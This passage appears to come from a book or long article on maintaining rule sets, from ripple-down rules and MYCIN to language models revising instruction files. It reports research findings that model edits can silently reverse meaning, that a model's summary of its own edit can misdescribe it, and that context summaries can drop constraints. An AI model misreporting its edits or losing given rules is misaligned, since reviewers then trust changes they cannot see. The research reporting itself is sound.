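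The reply is convincing about the work of correcting rules, and it suggests that a person can usually follow one answer without going through many layers of exceptions. But a rule set with few layers can still be enormous. With 25 rules at the top, 25 exceptions to each, and 25 exceptions to each of those, three layers contain 16,275 rules. Automatic copying saves the expert's time but doesn't reduce the number of copies to read.

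The shop could define "a colleague is handling the case" once and use the definition wherever it applies. It would then have only one definition to edit, but it could no longer be sure that a correction would affect only one rule's messages. Researchers tried something like this with nested ripple-down rules, in which one small rule set can define a condition for another. Richards notes that this makes maintenance harder, because changing one concept can alter others, and the user has to keep their connections in mind.

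Advocates of ripple-down rules can fairly say that a pathologist looking at a wrong report doesn't need to survey 16,000 rules. But the shop's manager needs something like a survey before promising customers a quick reply to every complaint about a double charge. Reading the double-charge rule isn't enough, because its exceptions, and the exceptions to those, determine which complaints count as urgent. The manager can run the whole rule set on last year's messages and look at the double-charge complaints it classified as ordinary.

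Gaines and Compton suggest another remedy for a set that has grown too large. Once enough cases have accumulated, a program can learn a smaller set of ripple-down rules from them, which staff can keep correcting in the same way. On the Garvan data, this would have replaced 550 rules with 174. The smaller set would be quicker to read, but its rules would be new to the people maintaining it.

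## Rule sets revised by a language model

About half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, and engineers had to make every change themselves. A language model can draft a new rule in seconds, so the work that wore out those engineers may now take very little effort. But fast revisions are useful only if the rules stay correct and readable. When models revise rule text repeatedly, it may keep growing, or a single rewrite may erase most of it.

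### The case for cheap upkeep

Weng, the programmer whose coding model maintains game-playing programs, is optimistic that language models can maintain rule sets. Weng thinks the rules in older systems were often good enough but took too much work to maintain. People would add a rule to fix one case and break another, and before long nobody dared to delete anything. Weng argues that a coding agent can read the failures, edit the rules, rerun the tests and record what it tried, all without tiring.

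Weng's best example is Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. The agent, Codex running GPT-5.4, wrote a program that plays the game without a neural network. An early version scored 99, and later ones reached 864, the highest possible score.

| Score | What the program did |
|---|---|
| 387 | Moved the paddle to where the ball would land |
| 507 | Also aimed off-centre after 1,024 steps without a point, to knock the ball out of a repeating loop |
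| 839 | Also aimed three steps ahead of a fast, low ball instead of six |
| 864 | Also phased out the off-centre aim as the ball came close, and allowed for a small drift of the paddle, both only after the first wall of bricks was gone |

Each gain after 387 came from a special case that a person can read and understand. However, the last one was added partly to fix a problem caused by an earlier one. Aiming off-centre got the ball out of its loop, but late in the game it could pull the paddle away from the ball.

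Weng defines "coupling complexity" as the number of interdependent rules, states, tests, feedback signals and past constraints that an agent must consider at once to make one change. By this measure, adding a nested exception to the shop's rules is simpler than putting a new rule at the top of an ordered list. Weng expects stronger models, better tests and cleaner divisions between parts to raise the coupling complexity that an agent can manage, but a rule set that only grows will eventually exceed any such limit.

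An agent therefore has to fix each new failure and compress old patches into simpler rules. Breakout includes a small example of compression. The program originally phased out its off-centre aim only after the first wall. When the agent adapted the program to read the screen instead of the game's memory, it removed that condition and let the program phase out the aim throughout the game. The program still reached a score of 864.

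That is encouraging, but rules are easy to maintain in Breakout. The game never changes, every attempt gets a score immediately, and the agent can replay a failure any number of times. A shop may not hear about a misclassified message for weeks, if at all.

A program can score well without rules that would work in other situations. In another game, Montezuma's Revenge, which involves exploration, one run scored 400 points by carrying out 86 preset moves with almost no regard to what was on the screen. A person could read all 86, but they record one successful route and would be little use from a different starting position. Weng counts this as a failure of ordinary if-then rules and doesn't present it as a general solution.

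### Rule files that keep growing

The best evidence about growth comes from the instruction files, often called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that programmers write for coding agents to read at the start of each session. These files contain instructions for how to work rather than rules for classifying cases, but people revise them much as the shop revises its list. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a survey in which 78 percent of developers said they had changed such rules to correct an AI's mistakes, most often by adding a prohibition.

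Hassanzadeh Aliabadi studied a personal collection of notes and scripts that three agent tools edited every day for six weeks. Whenever an agent made a mistake that might happen again, the policy was to add a written rule or an automatic check. The rule text grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. Two days later, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi merged repeated clauses and cut long explanations by hand, reducing the text by 32 percent to 11,877 words. By day 41 it was back to 15,122.

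The text grew by about 690 words a day before its peak and 155 a day after the cut. The cut may have slowed later growth, or the text may have grown quickly at first just because the system was new. A length limit on the main file was less effective. That file shrank from 3,543 words to 1,435, but the rules moved into other files.

Growth is also common in larger samples. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) traced 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 software projects. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, an increase of 226 percent. People and agents rarely removed instructions one at a time. About two-thirds of deleted instructions disappeared in rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of a file. Chakrabarti followed 52 files through their first such rewrite and found that they grew by 2.8 percent per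 saved change before it and 4.8 percent after.

The longer an instruction had been in a file, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why it is there and don't want to risk removing it. Suppose the shop adds one rule per revision, and each rule has a 10 percent chance of deletion at every revision. All rules go eventually, and the list settles at about ten. Now suppose that the chance starts at 10 percent but halves every three revisions. The share of rules that nobody ever deletes is:

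(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.1 × 2<sup>−1/3</sup>) × (1 − 0.1 × 2<sup>−2/3</sup>) × … ≈ 0.61

The list then grows by about 0.61 rules per revision for as long as the shop keeps revising it, even if the message-sorting task never changes. Chakrabarti estimates from the real files that about three-quarters of instructions would never be deleted individually.

Besides forgetting, another possible explanation is that bad instructions are deleted early, leaving mostly good ones. Chakrabarti tested a model of this kind and it fitted the data poorly, but historical records can't rule out every such alternative.

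Deleting rules is also risky because two of them may cover the same cases. Suppose one rule marks any safety hazard as urgent and another marks any mention of smoke or sparks as urgent. Removing either might change none of the stored answers, but removing both could leave a dangerous hazard unmarked. Chakrabarti points out that a full check would have to try every combination of instructions. The median file has 39 instructions, which gives 2<sup>39</sup>, or about 550 billion, combinations. But a team doesn't have to find the shortest possible set. It can delete one rule at a time, rerun the tests after each deletion, and restore the rule if a test fails. A single pass takes 39 runs of the tests and won't remove both hazard rules, provided that the tests include a hazard.

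It is less clear how much growth hurts the agent that follows the rules. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) varied the length of such files from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the test instruction, and the presence of contradictions over 1,650 sessions. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi reports that the experiment found no statistically significant effect of length, order or conflicting instructions. However, the test instruction was trivial, and an agent that can follow it in a 500-line file may still misapply a difficult exception. The result also doesn't show that a person can understand a file of that length.

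Stronger models can make the growth worse. In an experiment by Chakrabarti, models had to work out hidden requirements from feedback and write instructions that covered them. After 15 rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 had written 1.7 times as many instructions as the reference set contained, Claude Sonnet 5 had written 3.1 times as many, and Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the three, had written 6.7 times as many.

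### What an audit by a model misses

If people won't delete old rules, a model could look for the outdated ones. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested this on the whole collection of documents, having three Claude models each check a copy three times and comparing their reports with a list of 47 statements known to be stale, such as a wrong count of files.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, finding about half of the 47 statements in an average run and 30 across its three runs. All nine runs missed the same 12. The audits missed many statements, but at least 93 percent of the findings in every run were correct. These figures may overstate how much the audits can find, because an earlier audit by a language model had supplied 22 of the 47 statements.

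The models were much better at spotting contradictions between current documents than at noticing outdated statements that no current document contradicted. The nine runs found 30 of the 37 stale statements that conflicted with another current file, but only 2 of the 5 that could be detected solely from the change history. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also planted errors, and the models found a wrong schedule in all 27 chances but an outdated deadline in only 3 of 9.

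An audit of the shop's rules would probably reveal that one gives customers ten days and another gives them fourteen. It would be less likely to reveal that the bank has shortened its holds to five days, because the shop's files contain no record of the change.

### Rewrites that erase the details

A model that rewrites the entire text has the opposite problem, because it may discard rules that are still needed. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observed this in Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model keeps written advice for itself and rewrites all of it after each task. At step 60, the advice was 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the model's accuracy was 66.7 percent. One step later, the advice had shrunk to 122 tokens and accuracy had fallen to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the model achieved with no advice. The paper calls this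 "context collapse".

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, describe a similar collapse in a list of lessons about household tasks in a text-based game. The list had 50 separate items and about 48,500 characters. In one revision, GPT-5 nano, a small model, merged them all into a single ten-step procedure of 1,960 characters. Many of the conditions that had distinguished one task from another disappeared. Three other models then tried 48 tasks with each version:

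| Model applying the lessons | No lessons | 50 items | One procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 15 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15 | 36 | 26 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 19 | 37 | 24 |

The procedure was still better than having no procedure, and this was a single run with a weak model as editor. But a reader might well prefer the procedure because it is short, tidy and numbered, and could easily mistake the collapse for a successful simplification.

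Text can also lose its meaning gradually. In another run, the highest-rated lesson began as advice on how to examine one object using another. After repeated edits, it became advice to prioritise actions that advance the current subgoal, which any agent would do anyway. The lesson had 99 votes by then, but many of them came from earlier versions with a different meaning.

The strongest evidence that the rewriting itself does harm comes from puzzles with coloured grids. Zhang, Lin and colleagues chose 19 that GPT-5.4 could solve without any lessons and gave it the correct solutions to learn from. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote lessons from all 19 solutions at once, but only 52.6 percent after ten rounds of updating the lessons after each puzzle. Choosing puzzles that the model had already solved exaggerates the fall somewhat, because a model can solve a puzzle once by luck. On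 a broader set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy over ten runs still fell from 58.5 percent without lessons to 38.5 percent after ten rounds of updates.

Newer models delay the decline but don't avoid it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues let four models manage their own notes over 400 steps and tested them on 50 new puzzles. GPT-5.5's score rose from 78 percent without notes to a peak of 80, then fell to 68. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 40 to 58, then fell to 48, still above its start. GLM 5.2 lost its whole gain, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 10 points below its starting score. With 50 puzzles, a 10-point change is only five answers, but all four models' scores fell from their peaks.

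Overall scores can stay the same when a rule is lost. Agents that work for hours have to summarise their own history when it gets too long, and *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examines what the summaries leave out. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't base the work on the original or wrap it. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. For the two models with the longest memory, task scores barely changed with the number of summaries. In records of real users' sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

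An agent may still behave well after losing an instruction. But the shop could also lose a rule without noticing, since accuracy on 200 ordinary messages may stay exactly the same if a rewrite drops the rule about electric shocks.

### Twenty edits to one document

A model that rewrites rules from experience must decide what to keep. Even when it only has to follow an editing instruction, a model can damage the text. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* using DELEGATE-52, a collection of documents and editing tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and programming.

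Each task is paired with one that reverses it. A model might split an organisation's accounts into files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original document, so a program can measure the damage without a human-written reference answer. The program breaks both versions into parts suited to the field, such as the ingredients and steps of a recipe, and compares them. It ignores harmless changes such as writing 0.2 kg for 200 g.

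Laban and colleagues put 19 models through ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. The final documents scored an average of about 50 percent for similarity to the originals. The best three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored 80.9, 73.1 and 71.5, so they lost about a quarter of the content.

The average loss of 25 percent over 20 edits came mostly from a few very damaging edits, while most edits did almost no harm. Round trips that lost at least 10 points accounted for about 80 percent of all damage. A team that checks the first few edits and finds them perfect could easily stop checking just before a bad one. Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest mostly left it in place but changed it, which is harder to notice.

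Scores fell as documents got longer. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. The shop's 200 rules, at about 20 tokens each, would come to about 4,000 tokens. Reorganising a whole document was also harder than making local changes to the text.

Of the 19 models, 17 kept Python programs essentially intact through all 20 edits, and Python was the only field where most models did so. This is a reason to store rules as code if a model will edit them. Damage to code is also easier to find, because a program can compare the old and new versions without needing a language model to apply the rules.

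Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's experience also supports using code, within limits. An automatic check stopped outdated counts in both completed test runs where it was active, while a written rule about time estimates made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a check meant to block dangerous commands had the same weakness as the shop's keyword search for hazards. It blocked a harmless edit that only quoted a dangerous command, and it missed a real one with an extra option in the middle.

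DELEGATE-52 doesn't test rule sets, and its tasks are more drastic than adding an exception to one rule. In the main experiment, the models had to write out each edited file in full, and nobody reviewed the result before the next edit. Basic tools for reading files, writing them and running code didn't help the four models tested with them, but those models often still wrote out the files themselves instead of using code to edit them. The results are therefore evidence against letting a model regenerate a long list, but much weaker evidence about a program that inserts one line and leaves the others unchanged.

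Newer models do better on the test. The tested version of GPT-4o scored 14.7, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5. Laban and colleagues' results stop at models from March 2026, and later models are probably better still. A team can check how well a newer model does by running the same kind of round trip on the team's own rules, for example by having the model regroup them by topic and then restore the original order.

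### A safer way to revise

The safest way to revise a rule set with a language model is to have the model propose one change at a time instead of writing the whole file. Each rule has a permanent number, so the model can propose changes such as "add this exception under rule 17" or "delete rule 41". An ordinary program then makes the change, so the text of the other rules can't change by accident. Medical Heuristic Learning has a similar safeguard, allowing each revision to add or remove no more than two rules.

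Zhang, Hu and colleagues built ACE, a system that stores advice as numbered items. A model writes small additions, ordinary code merges them into the list, and another step removes near-duplicates. The results were good, including on tasks close to classification. Accuracy rose from 70.7 to 78.3 percent on a test that involved labelling figures in financial reports with one of 139 types, and from 75.2 to 90.2 percent on medical diagnosis.

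These gains depended on reliable feedback. When ACE had no correct answers to learn from, its accuracy on the financial labels was 71.1 percent if it learned from training examples in advance, and 67.3 percent, worse than with no advice, if it learned during the test. ACE could tolerate some bad advice, as its accuracy was still 76.1 percent when Zhang, Hu and colleagues had a model supply harmful lessons at every fifth step.

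ACE prevents collapse partly by accepting long texts. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that models, unlike people, work better with long, detailed advice than with a concise summary. If they are right, a list can work well for the model that applies it and still be too long for the staff to follow.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested more directly which kinds of revision do harm. GPT-5.4 learned from the same sequence of puzzles under different restrictions:

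| What the model could do with its lessons | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Add, edit and delete | 43.2 |
| Only add | 50.0 |
| Add and delete, but not edit | 64.0 |
| Only add, without seeing earlier lessons | 70.0 |
| Write no lessons and use the solved puzzles directly | 76.6 |

Accuracy rose by about 21 points when the model could no longer edit rules, but fell by 14 when it could no longer delete them either. It may therefore be better to retire a rule that needs changing and write a new one than to keep adjusting its wording. The new rule should also get a new number. Otherwise, the old rule's record will be attached to it, as with the lesson that had 99 votes.

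The last row of the table is a good reason to keep the original cases. If the shop's list becomes too tangled to repair, a model can write a new one from all the stored messages at once, as GPT-5.4 successfully did with the 19 puzzles, instead of summarising a list that already contains mistakes. Gaines and Compton suggested much the same remedy for large sets of ripple-down rules, and it would be one way to do the compression Weng considers essential.

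The team also needs to keep every version. After GPT-5 nano had merged the 50 items, the next revision started from the merged procedure and produced a list of two. An automatic check for sudden drops in the number of items could have rejected the revision and restored the 50. Catching smaller losses requires regression tests for each rule and exception, since a single accuracy figure may not change when one rule disappears. Kang and colleagues, whose work Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites, found that changing an agent's rules and tools can break things that used to work, so they test every update against earlier behaviour.

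Tests of this kind prevent damage but don't keep a list short, so the shop also needs to schedule deletions. Every few months, it could switch off each rule in turn and rerun the stored messages to see which rules it still needs. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran a similar test on five past failures, giving Claude Sonnet 5.5 the original tasks with and without the fix that had followed each one. The model completed four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure did not return even without the fix. Three runs of each version are too few to prove that the fixes are unnecessary, and only one of the three cases properly tested a written rule. But the 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so repeating them after every change of model would be easy.

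A better model can make some rules unnecessary, but not those that record the shop's own decisions. A newer model may no longer need a rule against confusing a late parcel with a lost one. It will still need the rule that a charge is overdue after ten days, because the shop chose that limit.

Deletion works best when the person or model doing it knows what each rule is for. In another of Chakrabarti's experiments, models maintained a set of instructions for 51 rounds. Without notes, they ended with 211 percent more instructions than the reference set, compared with 1.4 percent more when they could attach a comment to each instruction about the failure that prompted it. Both groups met 44 percent of the hidden requirements, so the extra instructions did not help meet more of them. The reference set met about 86 percent.

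A smaller test used 11 real projects whose maintainers had rewritten their instruction files. The rewrites cut the average file from 111 instructions to 27, and the share of requirements that agents met fell from 42.1 to 37.5 percent. When a model pruned the old files using reconstructed comments, it kept an average of 92 instructions, and the share rose to 44.2 percent. A model without the comments kept 105, but the share fell to 37.6 percent, about as low as after the maintainers' much larger cuts.

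None of these tests makes it safe to delete a rule for a rare event. If no customer has reported an electric shock in the past year, switching off the shop's hazard rule would not change any recent answer. Chakrabarti recommends that a person approve deletions and that automatic pruning leave safety rules alone.

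## The reasons behind the rules

Chakrabarti's models were much better at deciding which instructions to delete when each instruction had a note about the failure that prompted it. A person who edits a rule set needs the same kind of information, but the rules rarely contain it. William Clancey, a computer scientist at Stanford University, found how much was missing when he tried to teach medical students with rules that already worked well.

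### What MYCIN's rules left out

The program MYCIN diagnosed infections and recommended drugs, using if-then rules that its developers wrote with the help of doctors. It did well in several formal evaluations, and it could display the rule behind any question it asked. Clancey's 1981 report *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* describes GUIDON, a program that used the same rules to tutor students. Clancey had expected to reuse MYCIN's explanations and was surprised by how little they helped.

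Suppose MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences, and a student types "why". The program answers that this will help determine whether the patient's immune system is suppressed. A second "why" gets the answer that this will help determine whether the patient takes steroids, and a third leads to the bacteria that may be causing the patient's meningitis. The student learns how the program uses each fact, but not how steroids and the bacteria are related.

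Clancey divides the missing knowledge into support, structure and strategy. Support is whatever makes a rule true. For example, steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. Structure is the set of categories that connect one rule to others. Steroids are grouped with other things that weaken a patient's defences, and these bacteria with the unusual causes of meningitis. Strategy is the plan for what to consider and when, such as checking for weakened defences to widen the list of possible causes.

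MYCIN's rule about alcoholics shows how a rule can hide all this. It suggests two kinds of bacteria if five conditions hold:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

The conditions look alike, but only the last is the medical evidence that the rule is about. The first three, which begin about 40 rules, set the context and make the program settle other questions first. The fourth keeps the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. A reader who doesn't know why the fourth is there could easily conclude that alcohol affects infections differently at 16. That reader would leave the condition in place for a 16-year-old who drinks heavily, even though its purpose implies that it shouldn't apply.

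Clancey reports that people other than the original authors found MYCIN's rules difficult to modify. Rebuilding them as a new system, NEOMYCIN, took many hours of consultation with those authors. One rule converts the protein level in a patient's spinal fluid into 18 weights for and against four types of meningitis. An expert's summary of the rule was that a low level suggests a virus and a high one suggests bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. A doctor who knows this summary can judge whether a new weight is reasonable, while one who has only the table of weights can do little more than check it for typing errors.

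MYCIN gave good advice even though its rules left out the reasons behind them. Clancey suggests that the uniform rules may have helped the program succeed, because they made knowledge easy to add. The missing reasons became a problem only when somebody wanted to teach the rules, change them or use them on a case that the people who wrote them hadn't expected.

### A rule about children's teeth

MYCIN has a short, clear rule against prescribing tetracycline to patients under 8. Anyone can apply it, but MYCIN doesn't contain the reason for it. The antibiotic settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth.

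Suppose a child of six has a dangerous infection and tetracycline is the only suitable drug at hand. A person who knows that the rule is meant to prevent dark teeth can see that death would be worse. Clancey writes, "You can deliberately break the rule because you understand it." Someone who knows only the rule must either withhold the drug or break the rule without knowing what harm that might do.

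Knowing the reason also helps people revise the rule. A colleague might propose an exception for a related drug that doesn't settle in bones, or for children whose adult teeth have finished forming early. Both exceptions make sense if the rule is meant to protect teeth but would be reckless if it were meant to protect the liver, and the rule's wording would be the same in either case. Someone who knows the reason can also see that the rule doesn't address whether a pregnant woman should take the drug while her baby's teeth are forming.

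An explanation can always be extended, for example by asking how the drug binds to bone, and then about the chemistry of the bond. Clancey argues that readers are usually satisfied once it reaches something familiar. Few people need to be told why blackened teeth are bad, so for someone maintaining the rules, "it stains permanent teeth" would be enough for most decisions.

A false reason can help people remember a rule but can be dangerous to rely on when changing it. Medical students used to learn that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited the explanation, though the rule still holds. A student who used the explanation to work out when the rule should fail could get the wrong answer.

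### What an author knows, and whether experts can report it

The shop's staff know things about their exception for pending charges that its text doesn't contain. They know it is meant to keep them from rushing to deal with a payment that the bank will probably cancel by itself. They remember the customer with the rug. They may also know of options they rejected, such as treating regular customers differently. If none of this answers a new colleague's question, the colleague can ask them.

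This works only while the people who wrote the rules are around and remember why they wrote them. The five thyroid rules with the note "possibly wrong see ken" were better documented than most, but the note was useful only while Ken still worked there.

Compton and Jansen raise a more basic objection. The problems of maintaining GARVAN-ES1 led them to conclude that experts never report how they reach a decision, but instead justify why it is correct. The justification is accurate and adequate in the context where someone asks for it, but it varies markedly from one context to another.

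The animals that Richards uses to explain ripple-down rules illustrate this. Someone explaining why a toad isn't a frog might point to its short back legs, but would probably mention its croaking when explaining why it isn't a leopard. Both answers are true, but neither describes how the person recognised the toad, and "short back legs" would be a poor general rule for finding toads.

In *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, Kang, Preston and Compton base the claim on watching experts during maintenance, not on a controlled experiment. Clancey independently noticed something similar in doctors, who often couldn't explain rules they believed and followed, or explained them so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken.

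"Never" still seems too strong. The shop's staff deliberately chose ten days as the limit for a pending charge because they knew when the bank normally releases a hold, and they can report that decision. Recognising an illness or an angry customer is different, because people do much of it unconsciously.

Recorded reasons are still useful despite this objection, because other people can check whether they are true. Tetracycline blackens teeth whether or not the doctor was thinking of teeth when refusing to prescribe it. If Compton and Jansen are right, a team should treat an expert's reason as a claim about the world and keep the case with it, so that later readers know which comparison the expert was making.

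The way people ask for reasons may also matter. Gruber (1991), in *Interactive Acquisition of Justifications*, argues that the techniques then used to collect experts' knowledge were best suited to "what" questions, while justifications naturally answer "why" questions. Gruber therefore proposes a method that turns "why" questions into "what" questions. At the shop, "Why is this message ordinary?" might become "What would have to be different for this message to be urgent?", which is easier to answer precisely and to test.

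### Reasons supplied by a language model

A language model can produce a plausible reason for any rule within seconds, even a rule that somebody added by mistake. If the staff paste in the exception for pending charges and ask why it exists, the model might reply that pending charges often disappear without action, so treating them as urgent would waste time. That reason is correct, but the model inferred it from the rule without knowing why anyone added it.

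A model that wrote a rule doesn't have a human author's memory of writing it. In a new session, it has no access to the earlier one unless somebody saved the records. Even in the same session, its explanation is newly generated text that may not match what produced the rule.

OpenAI's 2025 warning about invented reasoning is one reason to be careful, and the gap between Zhou and colleagues' rulebook and their final classifier is another. But both concern reasons for classifying a case, and neither team asked a model why it had written a particular rule and then checked the answer. Their results therefore don't show how often such answers are wrong.

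A reason can be useful even if it isn't why the rule was written. In Chakrabarti's test on 11 real projects, a model pruned instructions better with comments reconstructed afterwards than with no comments. A reconstructed comment can give an editor a sensible guess about what a rule protects. Without a label, though, nobody will later be able to tell it from a reason someone remembered, so the shop should mark it as a reconstruction and name the model that wrote it.

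### Rules that only seem to come from the data

Suppose the shop gives a model 200 messages, half of them marked urgent. The model writes the rule "If the message mentions a smell of gas, it is urgent." A program finds that the rule matches two messages, both urgent, and prints "precision: 100 percent" beside the rule. The model then adds the comment "Customers who mention gas consistently need urgent help."

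The model would probably have suggested the same rule without seeing any of the messages, because it has learned from other text that gas leaks are dangerous, though a reader will naturally think it found the pattern in the messages. If the rule had nothing to do with urgency, both matches would be right by chance a quarter of the time. With 90 percent precision, both would be right only about three times as often, so nearly all the reason for believing the rule comes from outside the data.

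CLIPPER did worse on average when its columns had meaningless names, which shows that knowledge of what the columns mean affects learned rules. Testing each rule on the training data can remove bad suggestions, but it doesn't show where the good ones came from.

The gas rule is still a good rule, but an editor who believes that it rests on two messages may later delete it for lack of evidence. An editor can just as easily make the opposite mistake and trust a bad rule. For example, a model might produce a rule that marks any mention of a lawyer as urgent, based on a common assumption, although this shop sends such messages to a separate office that answers within a week. If two training messages happen to fit the rule, its printed precision will make the assumption look like a finding about the shop's customers.

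To test whether the two gas messages led to the gas rule, the staff can remove them and have the model write rules from the other 198, repeating this perhaps twenty times because its output varies. They then do the same with all 200 messages. If the gas rule appears about equally often in both sets of runs, those two messages were not the reason for it, even if they are cited in the comment. To find out whether the rule works, the staff need to try it on new messages, regardless of where it came from.

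### What happens to meaning when a model edits

Models also edit text that people have written, including rules and the reasons for them. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) studied how this editing affects meaning.

They first recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a language model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 28 wrote most of the text themselves or didn't use the model at all, and their essays resembled those of the first group. The rest relied on it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 69 percent higher among heavy users than among people without the model. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with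 them.

The model may not have caused all of that difference. Access to it was random, but people chose how much to use it, and those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write.

The second experiment is closer to editing rules. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had received comments from an expert and written a second draft. The researchers gave the first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from expanding the essay to correcting only its grammar. A program then converted every draft into a position on a map where texts with similar meanings lie close together.

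The students' own revisions moved their essays slightly and in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in one direction. The shifts were largest when the models were asked to complete or expand an essay, but were still considerable when they were asked to make minimal edits or correct the grammar.

One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The edit removed "perhaps", added a condition and reversed the comparison, so the reason no longer supports the conclusion.

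The same kind of edit could turn "urgent unless the charge is pending" into "urgent if the charge is pending", but the experiment doesn't show how often that would happen. Position on the map depends on style as well as meaning, and the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent even in minimal edits. In their comments, the experts also asked for changes to the content, which conflicts with an instruction to correct only grammar. The models were also fairly small, and an opinion essay leaves more room for rewording than a one-line rule.

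A shop can catch many such changes in its rules by rerunning its stored messages, but it has no similar test for the recorded reasons. If a model tidies the notes and changes "the bank normally releases holds within ten days" to "the bank always releases holds within ten days", the rules will still classify every stored message correctly. The notes are also more like essays than the rules are. Repeated edits can gradually remove even important details, so it is safer to keep the original wording of each reason and add dated corrections below it.

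A description of an edit may also be wrong. If Claude Haiku had logged its work on the student's essay, "corrected grammar" would have matched its instructions but not the result. Whoever approves a change to a rule should compare the old and new text before reading the summary.

### A record for each rule

One advantage models have over most human authors is that they can document every revision with almost no effort. MYCIN's developers saw no need to record how they had fitted their rules together. People who used ripple-down rules did keep the case behind each rule, but mainly because the software stored it for them. A model can save the messages it looked at, the alternatives it tried and the test results before and after each change, even late in a long series of revisions.

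The most reliable parts of such a log are those an ordinary program can write, such as the message numbers, the old text and the test results. The log should also include the model's explanation, as a suggestion for someone to check. If the two are not kept separate, a team could trust a long and orderly log more than it should.

A team also has to keep the record short enough to use. Clancey warned that documenting knowledge in too much detail could turn an expert into "a taxonomist of his own knowledge". The table shows a minimum record for the shop's exception about charges pending for more than ten days.

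| Field | Entry | What a later editor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The bank normally releases a hold within ten days, so a longer one probably needs attention | Judge a new exception, such as a delay over a public holiday |
| Prompting cases | The desk message, pending for twelve days; compare the rug message, pending for one | Rerun both after a change |
| Author | Drafted by a model, with its version; approved by the head of support | Find someone to question |
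| Date | 4 March 2026 | See which policies and products existed then |
| Condition for removal | The bank changes how long it keeps holds | Know when to check the rule again |

An audit by a language model would probably miss some changes, such as the bank shortening its holds. The removal condition helps with these because it shows the staff which fact to check with the bank. The gas rule's purpose should also state that the idea came from general knowledge and has been tested on only two messages.

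The records for 200 rules, at about 60 words each, would total 12,000 words, so they should be in a separate file, linked by rule number. People who only need to classify a message can then ignore them. If a language model applies the rules, the staff should test it with and without the recorded purposes, because a model given a rule's purpose might follow that purpose where the written rule requires something else.

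The approver should be someone responsible for the results. That person may know things that aren't in any file, such as a phone call from the bank. Some rules also depend on a choice that data can't settle, such as how many ordinary customers should wait longer so that one urgent message gets a faster reply. A model can calculate the numbers, but the shop is accountable to the customers who wait.

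Approval means little if the reviewer just reads a convincing explanation and clicks "yes". In Fürnkranz and colleagues' experiments, people found rules plausible for reasons that had little to do with how well the rules worked, and in the essay study, heavy users were satisfied with text that they didn't think sounded like them. In a better review, the reviewer starts with both versions of the rule and a few stored messages, and predicts which messages will change class and why before seeing the test results. Occasionally, a colleague can slip in a deliberately wrong edit with a persuasive reason to see whether the reviewer notices.
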